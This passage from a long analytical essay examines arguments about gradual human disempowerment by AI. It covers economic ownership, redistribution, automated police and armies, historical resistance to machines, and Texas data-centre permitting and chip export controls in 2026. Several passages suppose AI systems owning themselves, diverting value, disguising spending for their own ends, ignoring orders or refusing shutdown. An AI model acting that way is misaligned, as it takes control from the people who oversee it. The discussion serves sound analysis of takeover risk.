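The model also implies that a government can make access to the scarce good less equal by dividing land equally. Once people have as many manufactured goods as they want, each person's access to the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset itself. Suppose Ann has 60 per cent of the purchasing power and 40 per cent of the land, Bob has the reverse, and both shares carry equal weight. Each then gets half the access. Dividing the land equally would raise Ann's share of access to 55 per cent and cut Bob's to 45, because his extra land had been making up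 for his lower purchasing power. Distributing land therefore helps only if the government knows what else people own.

Unlike land, energy is something companies can produce more of. High electricity prices attract new power stations, which bring prices back down, so AI companies might outbid households for a few winters but not permanently. The shortage would last if something else limited supply, such as a lack of grid connections or sites for solar panels. Land would then again be part of the shortage, and the owners of the sites would collect much of the extra money.

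### Could AI systems become the landlords?

Humans as a group lose their property only in the last row of the table, where AI-run companies own everything. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Alexander's essay on the ascended economy, say that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but they don't explain how many would or how this would happen.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, objects to this part of the argument in particular. It agrees that people will stop earning wages, but questions whether AI systems rather than humans would end up with the capital. It considers three cases. If AI systems aren't paid, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If they are paid, their wages may fall to the bare cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies. If they earn much more than that, governments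 can tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people. On this view, economic power becomes very concentrated, but in the hands of a few humans.

The post's author also didn't see why competition would favour AI systems that own property. An investor who wants to keep up can let her AI make as much money as possible without supervision, and the money still belongs to her. People might give AI systems property rights out of pity, but competition wouldn't force them to.

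Commenters disputed the claim about low wages. One wrote that it would prove monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, since humans would multiply until they could barely survive. The author answered that AI systems that spend all their pay on computing time can't save up wealth to bid with. The commenter replied that the same reasoning would imply that no company can grow. They argued that some AI systems, like some companies, would earn more than they cost to run and use the difference to gain a lasting advantage. The author accepted that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but thought they might come close.

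Taxing AI systems could also be harder than the post suggests. One commenter under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compared it to taxing corporations, which can disguise one kind of spending as another. An AI-run company could describe a new data centre as a business expense when it mainly served the AI's own purposes. The author considered this a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems want, and noted that it would work even if they earned no wages and owned nothing.

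Human owners could lose effective control in this way while keeping their titles. The post itself describes a world where people can compete only by using AI systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they create. If such a system managed all ten of a person's plots, she would receive 2 of the 200 they earned. With her wage she would have 3 a year, too little to rent even one of her own plots. This requires badly misaligned AI, as the author says, so the owner's objection is much stronger if people can trust the systems that manage their property.

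Jan Kulveit, replying in the comments, compared human owners to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or where it goes. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. The comparison shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that owners would give up that power without a fight.

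### Redistribution and the shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving the problem with taxes and redistribution would shift the burden from the economy to the state. When a government lives on taxes from people's work, it needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead hands out wealth that AI systems produce, people depend on the government, but it no longer needs their work or cooperation. In the invented country, the 90 landless people would have somewhere to live for as long as the government kept paying them 19 a year.

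The post's author asked why this would be new, since property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter answering for Kulveit replied that wages limit what a person can lose. Someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. Likewise, in the example of the plots, a person whose land was confiscated before automation still earned 10 and could rent a plot for 2. After automation, she earns 1 and needs 20 to rent one.

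Governments could reduce this dependence by giving people assets instead of yearly payments. The post suggests that governments use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. In the invented country, the government could give each landless person one plot, which would take 9 per cent of the land, and forbid them to sell it. The new owners would need courts to protect their titles, but wouldn't need parliament to renew their income every year. Trammell and Patel discuss a similar limit on spending, because someone who has spent their capital in a world without wages has almost no way to earn it back.

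It is easier to choose land to invest in than companies. Kulveit doubted that people could buy a share of the whole economy while technology was transforming it. His paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The commenter who replied on his behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Another commenter replied that these barriers to investing apply to AI systems at least as much as to people. According to a later comment in the thread, they would also tend to concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest, which seems right.

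Governments would also have to decide what to tax. Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, and if natural resources bring in only 5 per cent of income, it could pay for basic needs but do little about inequality. It might therefore prevent absolute disempowerment but do little about relative disempowerment. To reduce inequality, Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on capital, but owners can avoid it by investing elsewhere. They calculate that if new investment went to a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or after a year at a 100 per cent return. Countries would therefore have to agree on a tax, and any country that stayed out might soon outgrow the rest.

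The effect of a tax on capital also depends on who receives the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that taxing capital, including computers and robots, reduces income inequality in the short run if the government pays out the revenue as a basic income. The reduction is smaller if the revenue subsidises wages, and inequality rises if it subsidises AI. A government worried about falling behind its rivals might well subsidise AI.

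The models don't show whether owners would accept such taxes, which is a political question. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that innovators may use their growing wealth to resist redistribution. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments won't need to reward hard work and voters regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. One commenter on the LessWrong post feared that a government or a few very rich owners would eventually want to use the resources that people consume for something else. The post's author answered that keeping everyone alive would cost them very little.

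Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue progressively and restricting what AI systems may own, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule cuts into profits, the more firms gain by evading it. The state's interests would also change. In the invented country, wages make up a third of all income before automation and about half of one per cent afterwards. A government that taxed all income at the same rate would then lose very little revenue if the 90 landless people stopped paying.

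## Gradual Disempowerment (2025) on the state: police and armies without people

A government that didn't need most people's taxes would still need people to staff its offices and armed forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats this need as one of the main reasons states look after the people they rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need, and that votes and legal rights would then protect people much less than they do now.

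### Taxpayers, officials and soldiers

Workers pay taxes, so a government has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Officials turn laws into pensions, permits and arrests, and they can work slowly, leak documents or resign if they think an instruction is wrong. Soldiers and police enforce the government's decisions. A government that mistreats these people risks losing revenue, competent administration or the loyalty of its army.

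Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate these jobs for much the same reasons as companies. Software is faster and cheaper, and rival states will be using it. They write that governments may come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this view reasonable if the AI systems are trustworthy, and compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about whether citizens could still change their government, which is a separate question from whether they would be better governed.

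Governments in rich democracies spend enormous sums on pensioners, most of whom don't work or fight, because pensioners vote. So usefulness can't be the whole explanation for why states look after people. But elections also depend on people doing their jobs. Officials have to count the votes, judges have to uphold the result, and soldiers have to stand aside when the president they served has lost.

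Dependence on people doesn't guarantee decent treatment either. One commenter under the post observed that even terrible governments mostly haven't starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and credited this to the governments' need for workers. But the Khmer Rouge, whose economy ran almost entirely on human labour, killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years. Needing people gives rulers a reason to avoid such cruelty, but some will commit it anyway.

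### Two checks inside a human army

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a human security force limits a ruler in two ways. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a ruler can't turn them too far against it, and they can refuse orders. Refusal matters once the ruler has given an order, but the troops' ties to the population can restrain the ruler earlier, because a ruler who expects a mutiny may never tell them to fire.

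In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers sent against demonstrators joined them instead, and the Tsar abdicated within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, and his army went in under other officers. A single refusal therefore achieves little unless enough others follow, and a government that expects refusals can look for more willing troops. Bahrain, for example, has long recruited Sunni Muslims from abroad to police a mostly Shia population.

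Automation could take this much further. Suppose a ruler orders 10,000 soldiers to clear a square and half of them refuse. She has 5,000 left. If she had already replaced 9,000 of them with machines, and half of the remaining 1,000 soldiers refused, she would have a force of 9,500. She would not have to worry about the machines refusing because they had relatives in the crowd or objected to the order.

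The machines would still need fuel, repairs and software updates, so some of the power to refuse might pass from soldiers to technicians, who could eventually ground a fleet of drones by walking out. But there would be far fewer technicians than there were soldiers, the ruler could pay them extremely well, and they wouldn't have to face the people the machines were used against. Once machines could repair other machines, the ruler would no longer face even this check.

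Engineers could try to train the machines to refuse some orders, such as an order for police robots to fire on a peaceful crowd. This might protect people quite well if a ruler couldn't secretly have the robots retrained. But a machine that can refuse an order to shoot might also refuse an order to shut down, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep control of it. A legislature would have to decide which orders the machines may refuse and find a way to inspect the machines.

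Rulers have also depended on the people just below them. Another commenter under the post pointed out that medieval kings held their thrones with the consent of powerful lords, and that Chinese generals sometimes executed emperors who had lost their confidence. A ruler whose army obeys her directly has less to fear from her generals. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI wouldn't prevent this, because the human it keeps involved could be the ruler herself. As Bessent describes it, the understanding also wouldn't stop governments from automating their police.

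### What oil states show

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from outside the domestic economy, usually oil sales, and hardly needs to tax its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare these countries to a state that lives on AI revenue. If a government that doesn't need taxpayers listens to them less, oil states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

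In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found this pattern in data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule both inside and outside the Middle East. He tested three possible explanations: governments with oil money keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, they buy stronger security forces, or their economies grow without the social changes that usually bring democracy. He found at least limited support for all three, and the first two closely resemble the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

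Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries that rely on oil differ from other countries in many ways, and some might have been dictatorships without it. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such effect, and some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

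Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long period as a whole obscures a turning point in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and they found that oil has made transitions to democracy less likely since. If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters a great deal. A government would still need its own taxpayers if AI revenue went to companies abroad, but might not if it owned the data centres.

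*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo et al., 2013) avoids some of the problems of comparing nations by comparing towns within Brazil. These towns receive more federal money once their population passes certain thresholds, and towns just above a threshold should otherwise resemble those just below it. The extra money led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. This supports the idea that politicians behave worse with money they haven't had to raise from voters, although a corrupt town government is far less extreme than a government that has stopped serving anyone.

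Oil seems to help existing dictators stay in power more than it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison with oil states is therefore more worrying for citizens of countries that are already authoritarian than for Americans or Germans. But it also understates the danger, because even the richest oil state has needed people to serve as police, judges and soldiers. No country has yet been able to do without taxpayers and soldiers at the same time, so data on oil can't settle what would happen to a country that could.

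### A few commanders, or none

The argument about states can conclude that most people lose control or that everyone does, and the two conclusions are easy to confuse. Suppose a president replaces most of her army and civil service with machines that obey her. She can ignore elections and crush protests, so nearly everyone else in the country has lost control of the state. But she can still have a data centre closed with one phone call. Humanity as a whole loses control only if she and every ruler like her lose it too.

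| | A few people command the force | Nobody commands the force |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have the data centre closed | The ruler and her trusted circle | Nobody |
| What has to happen first | Machines replace most soldiers and officials, and obey the ruler | Machines stop obeying, or rulers are bypassed or give up their authority |
| What other citizens could try | Persuading the ruler, or dividing her circle | Very little, if the machines resist |

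Fewer taxpayers, fewer soldiers and better surveillance all make it easier for a small group to rule, but they don't explain how that group would lose control of its own machines. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity may lose control, so their argument depends on the right-hand column of the table.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power may become extremely concentrated and objects only to this last step. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and the author thinks perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI systems were trustworthy, these people could ask the systems whether they were about to lose everything and get an honest answer. There would be few enough of them to make a deal. At worst, they could wait in bunkers while their machines competed, then take what the machines had won. The author guesses that a world where AI systems do what people want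 but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The president could lose control if the machines ignored her orders, as they ignore the generals in Christiano's 2019 post. But that requires misaligned AI, and *Gradual Disempowerment* was meant to describe a danger that remains even if no machines rebel.

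Kulveit suggested another route in the comments by asking whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the American state in general, officials would approve decisions that nobody had really made. If they served a particular person, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which he expected both the state and its citizens to fight. He also thinks leaders often serve the institutions they nominally run. A chief executive, for example, can't stop chasing growth without losing her job.

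The post's author asked why leaders wouldn't notice that the machines were serving the institution and change their instructions. He also asked why AI systems loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official aims, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's account especially needs an answer to the first question. An institution can pressure a leader today because the thousands of people in it can obstruct or replace her. If machines did their work and took instructions from her, she might become more powerful than any president before her.

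Leaders might also give up control knowingly. One of the paper's co-authors imagined someone accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterward. Each person who accepts gains an advantage in the meantime, which puts pressure on others to do the same. The post's author replied that this still sounded like misalignment, since the leader could hand control to an AI that represented her interests. The co-author answered that safer systems may perform worse, so competitors might choose unsafe ones even when safe ones exist.

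The post's author also tried to make the best case against his own view. With about twenty leading companies and several blocs of countries, hundreds of people might have to agree. They wouldn't expect to die, so they would have less reason to make sacrifices. Their AI systems might also be unable to trust one another, because each would first have to inspect the other's training data and code, and no government would let a rival's AI do that. The co-author added that even people who want a deal can fail to agree on how to share its benefits. The author found this story coherent but unlikely.

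In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay from February 2025, Kulveit argues that people who expect loyal AI advisers overlook where those advisers would come from. A citizen's AI will be the product of a powerful company or government, not something she runs in her garage, and weaker AI systems will already have changed how its maker works. He also says that gradual disempowerment increases the risk of coups, a claim that fits the left-hand column of the table better than the right.

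*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore makes a good case that most people could lose control of their governments, but a much weaker case that everybody would. The difference may not matter much in daily life to someone outside the president's circle, but it affects whether anyone can reverse the outcome, because a human ruler can change her mind or die, and her circle can overthrow her.

### What Jedlička thinks the story leaves out

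The account of the president's rise to power assumes that nobody stops her. Jedlička criticizes this kind of gap in a paper posted in August 2026. He traces it to a habit of describing technology as driving events while society only reacts, although people have repeatedly fought back during periods of rapid technical change.

The feedback Jedlička finds missing would slow automation. For example, if automation put people out of work, they might vote for a party that taxes it, and firms would then automate less. He doesn't estimate how strong such feedback would be, and he says his framework isn't a predictive model. A story that left the feedback out could still be right if it turned out to be weak.

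He has reasons to think they would be strong. The people who lose their jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Ideas can spread quickly even when the grievances behind them grow slowly. Opposition might also grow before machines have replaced many people, because whether the public blames AI for lay-offs matters more than whether AI caused them.

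Jedlička sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI companies' training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI because studios still needed scripts from people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear.

Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and savings depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. Some people may also become attached to AI companions, while others may resent AI systems that watch or direct them. The loyalists would have money and probably the government on their side. He therefore doesn't predict that resistance would win, and he allows that a defeated revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

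Jedlička's other main complaint is that gradual stories assume technology will spread in much the same way everywhere. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a "global and permanent" loss of control. Jedlička expects AI to affect Europe, with its strong labour protections, differently from the United States, and he expects the Chinese Communist Party to keep AI under tight control. If one large country kept a human army and a government that answered to its citizens, humanity wouldn't have lost control everywhere.

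Kulveit and colleagues' argument, however, can hold even if countries automate at different speeds, as long as the early ones become strong enough to put pressure on the rest. Jedlička doesn't explain how a slower country would defend itself. His example of China also supports their argument. A party that can restrain AI companies can just as easily order an automated police force, and would face fewer courts and newspapers that might object. Different political systems may lead to different kinds of disempowerment, with Chinese citizens losing influence to the party and American citizens losing it to companies.

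### Machine-breakers in 1812 and 1830

Jedlička's historical examples are two English revolts. The Luddites were textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812. In the Swing Riots, which he dates to 1830–1834, farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. He uses these revolts to show that people organise against machines when their livelihoods are at stake, though he concedes that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived.

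Parliament responded to the Luddites by making frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813, and the machines stayed. Human soldiers didn't stop the repression, though at least one refused to take part. At Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, a militiaman wouldn't fire on the attackers, saying he might hit his brothers, and a court martial sentenced him to a flogging. The other defenders kept shooting. The Luddites lost while both checks that Kulveit and colleagues describe were in place, which suggests that human soldiers protect a minority of workers rather poorly.

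The courts punished the Swing rioters harshly as well, hanging 19 and transporting about 500 to Australia. But the labourers achieved more than Jedlička's concession implies. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale, and that the riots were the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Labour was so cheap that a threshing machine saved many farmers very little, so fear of another riot was enough to deter them. A company that could replace its whole staff with AI would have far more to lose by giving in.

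The riots also had a political effect. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more middle-class men but not to the labourers, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

The threat of disorder can therefore win concessions from a government even when its soldiers win every fight, because the people in power fear the next one. This supports Jedlička's view that resistance changes the path of events, but the effect depends on that fear. The voters of 1831 had seen burning hayricks and didn't know where the trouble would stop. A government that could reliably prevent riots would have less reason to concede anything.

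### Could police stop a revolt before it starts?

*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that AI-equipped security forces could watch everyone and act against dissent before it grows. Jedlička says the paper mentions open conflict only in passing and simply assumes that such forces would hold back a revolution. The paper could say more about how they would do so, but one of the theories Jedlička himself cites contains a plausible mechanism.

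In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the police have already detained the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with the first stone-thrower, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting before they join.

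A government that knew everyone's threshold could prevent the riot with one arrest. No police force has ever known this, partly because people hide what they think of their rulers, sometimes even from friends. This helps explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who make them. Software that reads private messages and tracks who meets whom might uncover much more of what people hide, without needing many human informers, who might change sides.

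But an arrest can also make people angry. If detaining one person lowered everybody else's threshold by 1, the person who needed two others would now need only one, the next would need two, and all 99 people left in the square would riot. The police would have to predict the effect of their own arrests on millions of people who react to one another. They might succeed by offering some people jobs or better flats instead of arresting them, but they might also badly misjudge the reaction.

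Jedlička casts doubt on smooth scenarios by stressing how hard upheaval is to predict. But he says in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI could plausibly anticipate such events, and might even trigger or steer them. If it could, a government with that AI could foresee upheaval while rebels still could not, and the rebels would lose the chance that unpredictability gives them. So the two papers disagree less about whether AI could prevent a revolt than about whether people would revolt before a government had such an AI.

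### Which comes first, resistance or the automated force?

People have the most reason to resist once they have lost their jobs, but they are best able to resist while governments still need human workers and soldiers. It is unclear how long these periods would overlap.

If AI replaces office workers first, unemployed accountants might be marching for years while most police officers are still human and have unemployed relatives. Software can write reports and review contracts without a body, but a machine that patrols a housing estate or searches a flat needs a capable one, which somebody has to build in large numbers. However, surveillance is also a kind of office work. The analysts who read messages and decide whom to watch might be among the first police employees a government replaced, so it might be able to identify the organisers of a march well before it could arrest them without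 human officers.

Rising wages could also delay the protests. If pay rises before it collapses, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, workers would be doing well while a strike could still hurt, and would become desperate at about the time employers stopped needing them. The period in which workers had both a strong reason to strike and the leverage to do so effectively might be very short.

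In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz points out that the process is "gradual" relative to stories of sudden takeover, and might still take only a handful of years. Mass movements are usually slower. The Chartists, who campaigned for votes for British working men, presented their first petition to Parliament in 1839, but Britain did not give nearly all men the vote until 1918. A movement against AI could communicate more easily, and in democracies its members can already vote, but it would still have to win elections, pass laws and see them enforced.

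Jedlička's most useful answer to the problem of timing is what he calls the "social singularity". This is a break in society caused by people expecting the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. The break could come years before the technology does. Depositors who believe their bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who believe AI will take their jobs might restrict it before it can, so predicting disempowerment would help to prevent it.

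For this to work, people would have to make the right demands in time. Winning retraining schemes and higher unemployment pay would leave the police free to automate, while a law requiring human officers to carry out arrests would keep a check in place for later disputes, including those about jobs. Jedlička doesn't say which demands a movement should make, and people who fear for their salaries have little obvious reason to start by demanding human police.

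An early revolt could also backfire. He notes that the gradual scenario might seem correct for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning. If soldiers hesitated during that unrest and the government survived, its ministers would learn that they couldn't rely on human troops. This would give them a strong reason to replace the troops, and frightened voters might agree.

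## Power, chips and market access in 2026: three uses of human control

Governments were already using several of these controls in 2026. In August the governor of Texas stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the European Commission had just gained the power to take AI models off the European market. People still ran the grid, the ports and the courts, as they do at the start of the slow-failure stories.

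Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, a little under 2 per cent of world consumption, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency expects them to use roughly twice as much in 2030, or about 3 per cent. Although this share is small, data centres cluster in a few places, so one grid operator can delay a good deal of the industry.

### The queue in Texas

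The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that covers most of the state, and large users have to apply to it for a connection. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), ERCOT was considering requests for 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90 per cent of the new requests came from data centres. If all of those ran constantly, they would use about 3,700 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, nearly eight times what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

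Most of the large projects proposed in Texas will never be built. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT sorted them in September, putting 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in the top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 GW in a second tier that needed more study. It left another 373, totalling 302.2 GW, out of the current round. The head of Vistra, an electricity company, expected only 12 to 15 GW of data centres to be in place by 2030.

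On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre in the queue before any more moved forward. The same day, ERCOT stopped its first group study of large users and stopped allowing data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. In *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn told its clients that this was not a moratorium on building. ERCOT had already planned to verify the projects, and now had to do it earlier. Data centres already running kept their supply.

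The audit was most useful for gathering information. Jacobs (2026), in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, reported that the utility commission had earlier asked 377 data centre firms about their use of water and power, and that only 28 replied. The new survey had more than 250 questions, including who owned and controlled each project, and a developer who ignored it would lose its chance of a connection. By early December, developers had answered for 95 per cent of the projects. People who can withhold electricity can evidently use that leverage to learn what they are supplying, which matters because several of the stories depend on officials being unable to see what to stop.

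The public learned much less. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that six had agreed. ERCOT then offered to publish only the county instead of exact coordinates. The developers also supply the answers themselves, and ERCOT can disqualify a project for a false statement only if someone detects it.

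### Data centres that bring their own power

The August pause applied only to connections to ERCOT's grid. About 50 Texas counties, including the area around El Paso, lie outside that grid, and a data centre with its own power station doesn't need a grid connection. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* quotes the chief executive of Kodiak Gas Services, which sells on-site generation, as saying the pause "does nothing but benefit" suppliers like his. An executive at another supplier said that customers who had once discussed contracts of five to seven years now wanted 15 to 20, because they had stopped thinking about the grid.

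Elizabeth Whitney, a government relations consultant, argued that Texas had encouraged developers to build off the grid by making them wait for connections. A campus that runs entirely on its own turbines can't draw on the grid when a turbine breaks down or sell its spare power, so she expected most of these campuses to ask for a connection eventually. By then they would be built and running, and the state and its grid operator would have less influence over them than before they opened.

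The state had a second way to reach these sites. A gas plant needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, and on 21 September Abbott told the commission to halt all permits sought by data centres until ERCOT had finished its audit. On paper, the two orders covered different sites:

| Data centre | Grid pause, from 3 August | Permit pause, 21 September to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
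| New, and needs ERCOT's grid | Can't connect | Can't get new permits |
| New, with its own gas plant | Not covered | Can't get new permits |
| New, in a county outside ERCOT | Not covered | Can't get new permits |
| Already running | Not covered | Affected only if it needs a new permit |

### The permits that kept coming

The environmental regulator still issued some permits after the governor's order. FracTracker, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, reviewed public records with the consumer organisation Public Citizen and found 35 steps the regulator had taken on data centre projects after the order. Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026) lists among them 11 approvals for managing stormwater, seven certified emissions estimates, and 14 permits that staff had fast-tracked or assigned to engineers. The governor's press secretary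 replied that the order covered approving permits, not processing them, and that the regulator had approved none.

On 19 October the regulator also denied issuing any permits. Two days later its spokesman said it had suspended them, according to Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026). The stormwater approvals had come from an automated filing system. Public Citizen's Kathryn Guerra said she had warned the regulator at a public meeting on 7 October, two weeks before it acted.

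Sam Law, a researcher at FracTracker, thought officials simply hadn't checked all of their automated systems when the pause began. To fix this, officials shut down the filing system and made applicants hand in their forms physically so that staff could read them. Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026) gives Law's estimate that the suspended approvals covered 5.2 square miles, where developers had been free to start clearing and digging. He suspected some were still at work and asked for an inspection.

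This episode resembles the ignored order in Christiano's 2019 post, but it was small and harmless. A governor's instruction reached the head of the agency, but software kept approving applications for a month. The software had no aims, outsiders could count the permits, and staff could still do the job by hand. If any of these conditions had been missing, the correction would have been slower. If the agency had dismissed the people who read applications, it would have had to choose between using the software and issuing no permits.

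Permits for large gas plants, by contrast, do seem to have stopped. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, checks the state's air permit database daily. It reported in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* that it saw no permits for gas plants meant for data centres for almost two months. Public Citizen's count included some air pollution permits, so the two records don't agree completely.

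### After the election

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centre approvals on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. On 13 November his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story republished by La Nación, reported that the regulator had resumed its normal reviews. The September order had told the regulator to wait for ERCOT's completed review, but the findings weren't due until 10 December. The grid pause seems to have continued, since National Law Review found no notice lifting it as of 28 November.

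The regulator approved around 5 GW of new on-site gas plants within about a week. One permit covers 620 gas engines, with a capacity of nearly 2.6 GW, that will supply a campus OpenAI is to use, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Data centres in Texas now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, compared with roughly 84 GW from all the gas plants operating in the state. Developers have built or begun building only about 3 GW of the permitted capacity.

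Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has said she won't be able to stop projects that already hold permits. Cleanview expected the regulator to approve another 4 to 8 GW before then. She is more willing than the current governor to stop projects, but there will be fewer that she can stop. A legislature could still restrict permitted plants, but the companies would have built them in good faith, and it would probably have to compensate them for what they lost.

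Cleanview concluded from satellite pictures that SpaceX had begun installing gas turbines at its new campus near Brownsville before the regulator approved them in November. But permits still mattered at a campus south of Dallas, built for Anthropic. It won't be connected to any utility and needs about 1,600 megawatts, but its developer held a permit for only 490. Cleanview didn't think the developer could get permits for the rest before Hinojosa took over.

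So Texas could and did stop new data centres from joining its grid. For eight weeks it also stopped the gas plants that would have replaced the grid. Its willingness to do so changed in November, since neither the regulator's powers nor the number of applicants had shrunk. The delay cost developers money, but the established electricity companies largely welcomed it because it would remove speculative rivals, and the sellers of gas engines did well. People living nearby may be harmed later, as the proposed gas projects would emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year along with local pollution.

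The politics differ from those in the stories, where a boom keeps people content. In a University of Texas at Austin and Texas Politics Project poll cited by New Project Media, 56 per cent opposed building data centres in their own communities and 29 per cent were in favour. Republicans and Democrats both fought projects. They objected mostly to noise, water use and electricity bills, and few were trying to keep humans in charge of AI. A developer who solved those problems might meet much less resistance.

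### Why chips looked easy to govern

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the best-known case for controlling AI through its hardware. They argued that compute has four useful properties:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas an algorithm spreads as soon as somebody publishes it.
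- It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and work out how many calculations they perform.
- Few firms can make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

Sastry and colleagues also warned that compute controls can be blunt, can concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them, and may weaken as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

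The United States had already put the idea into practice. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the rule to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay just under the limits. The controls were a real obstacle. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

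### Smugglers, suitcases and Chinese chips

A hall full of chips is much easier to detect than one server in a lorry. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because nobody keeps a register of where chips end up. The American agency responsible for the controls had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia, through which many of the chips passed.

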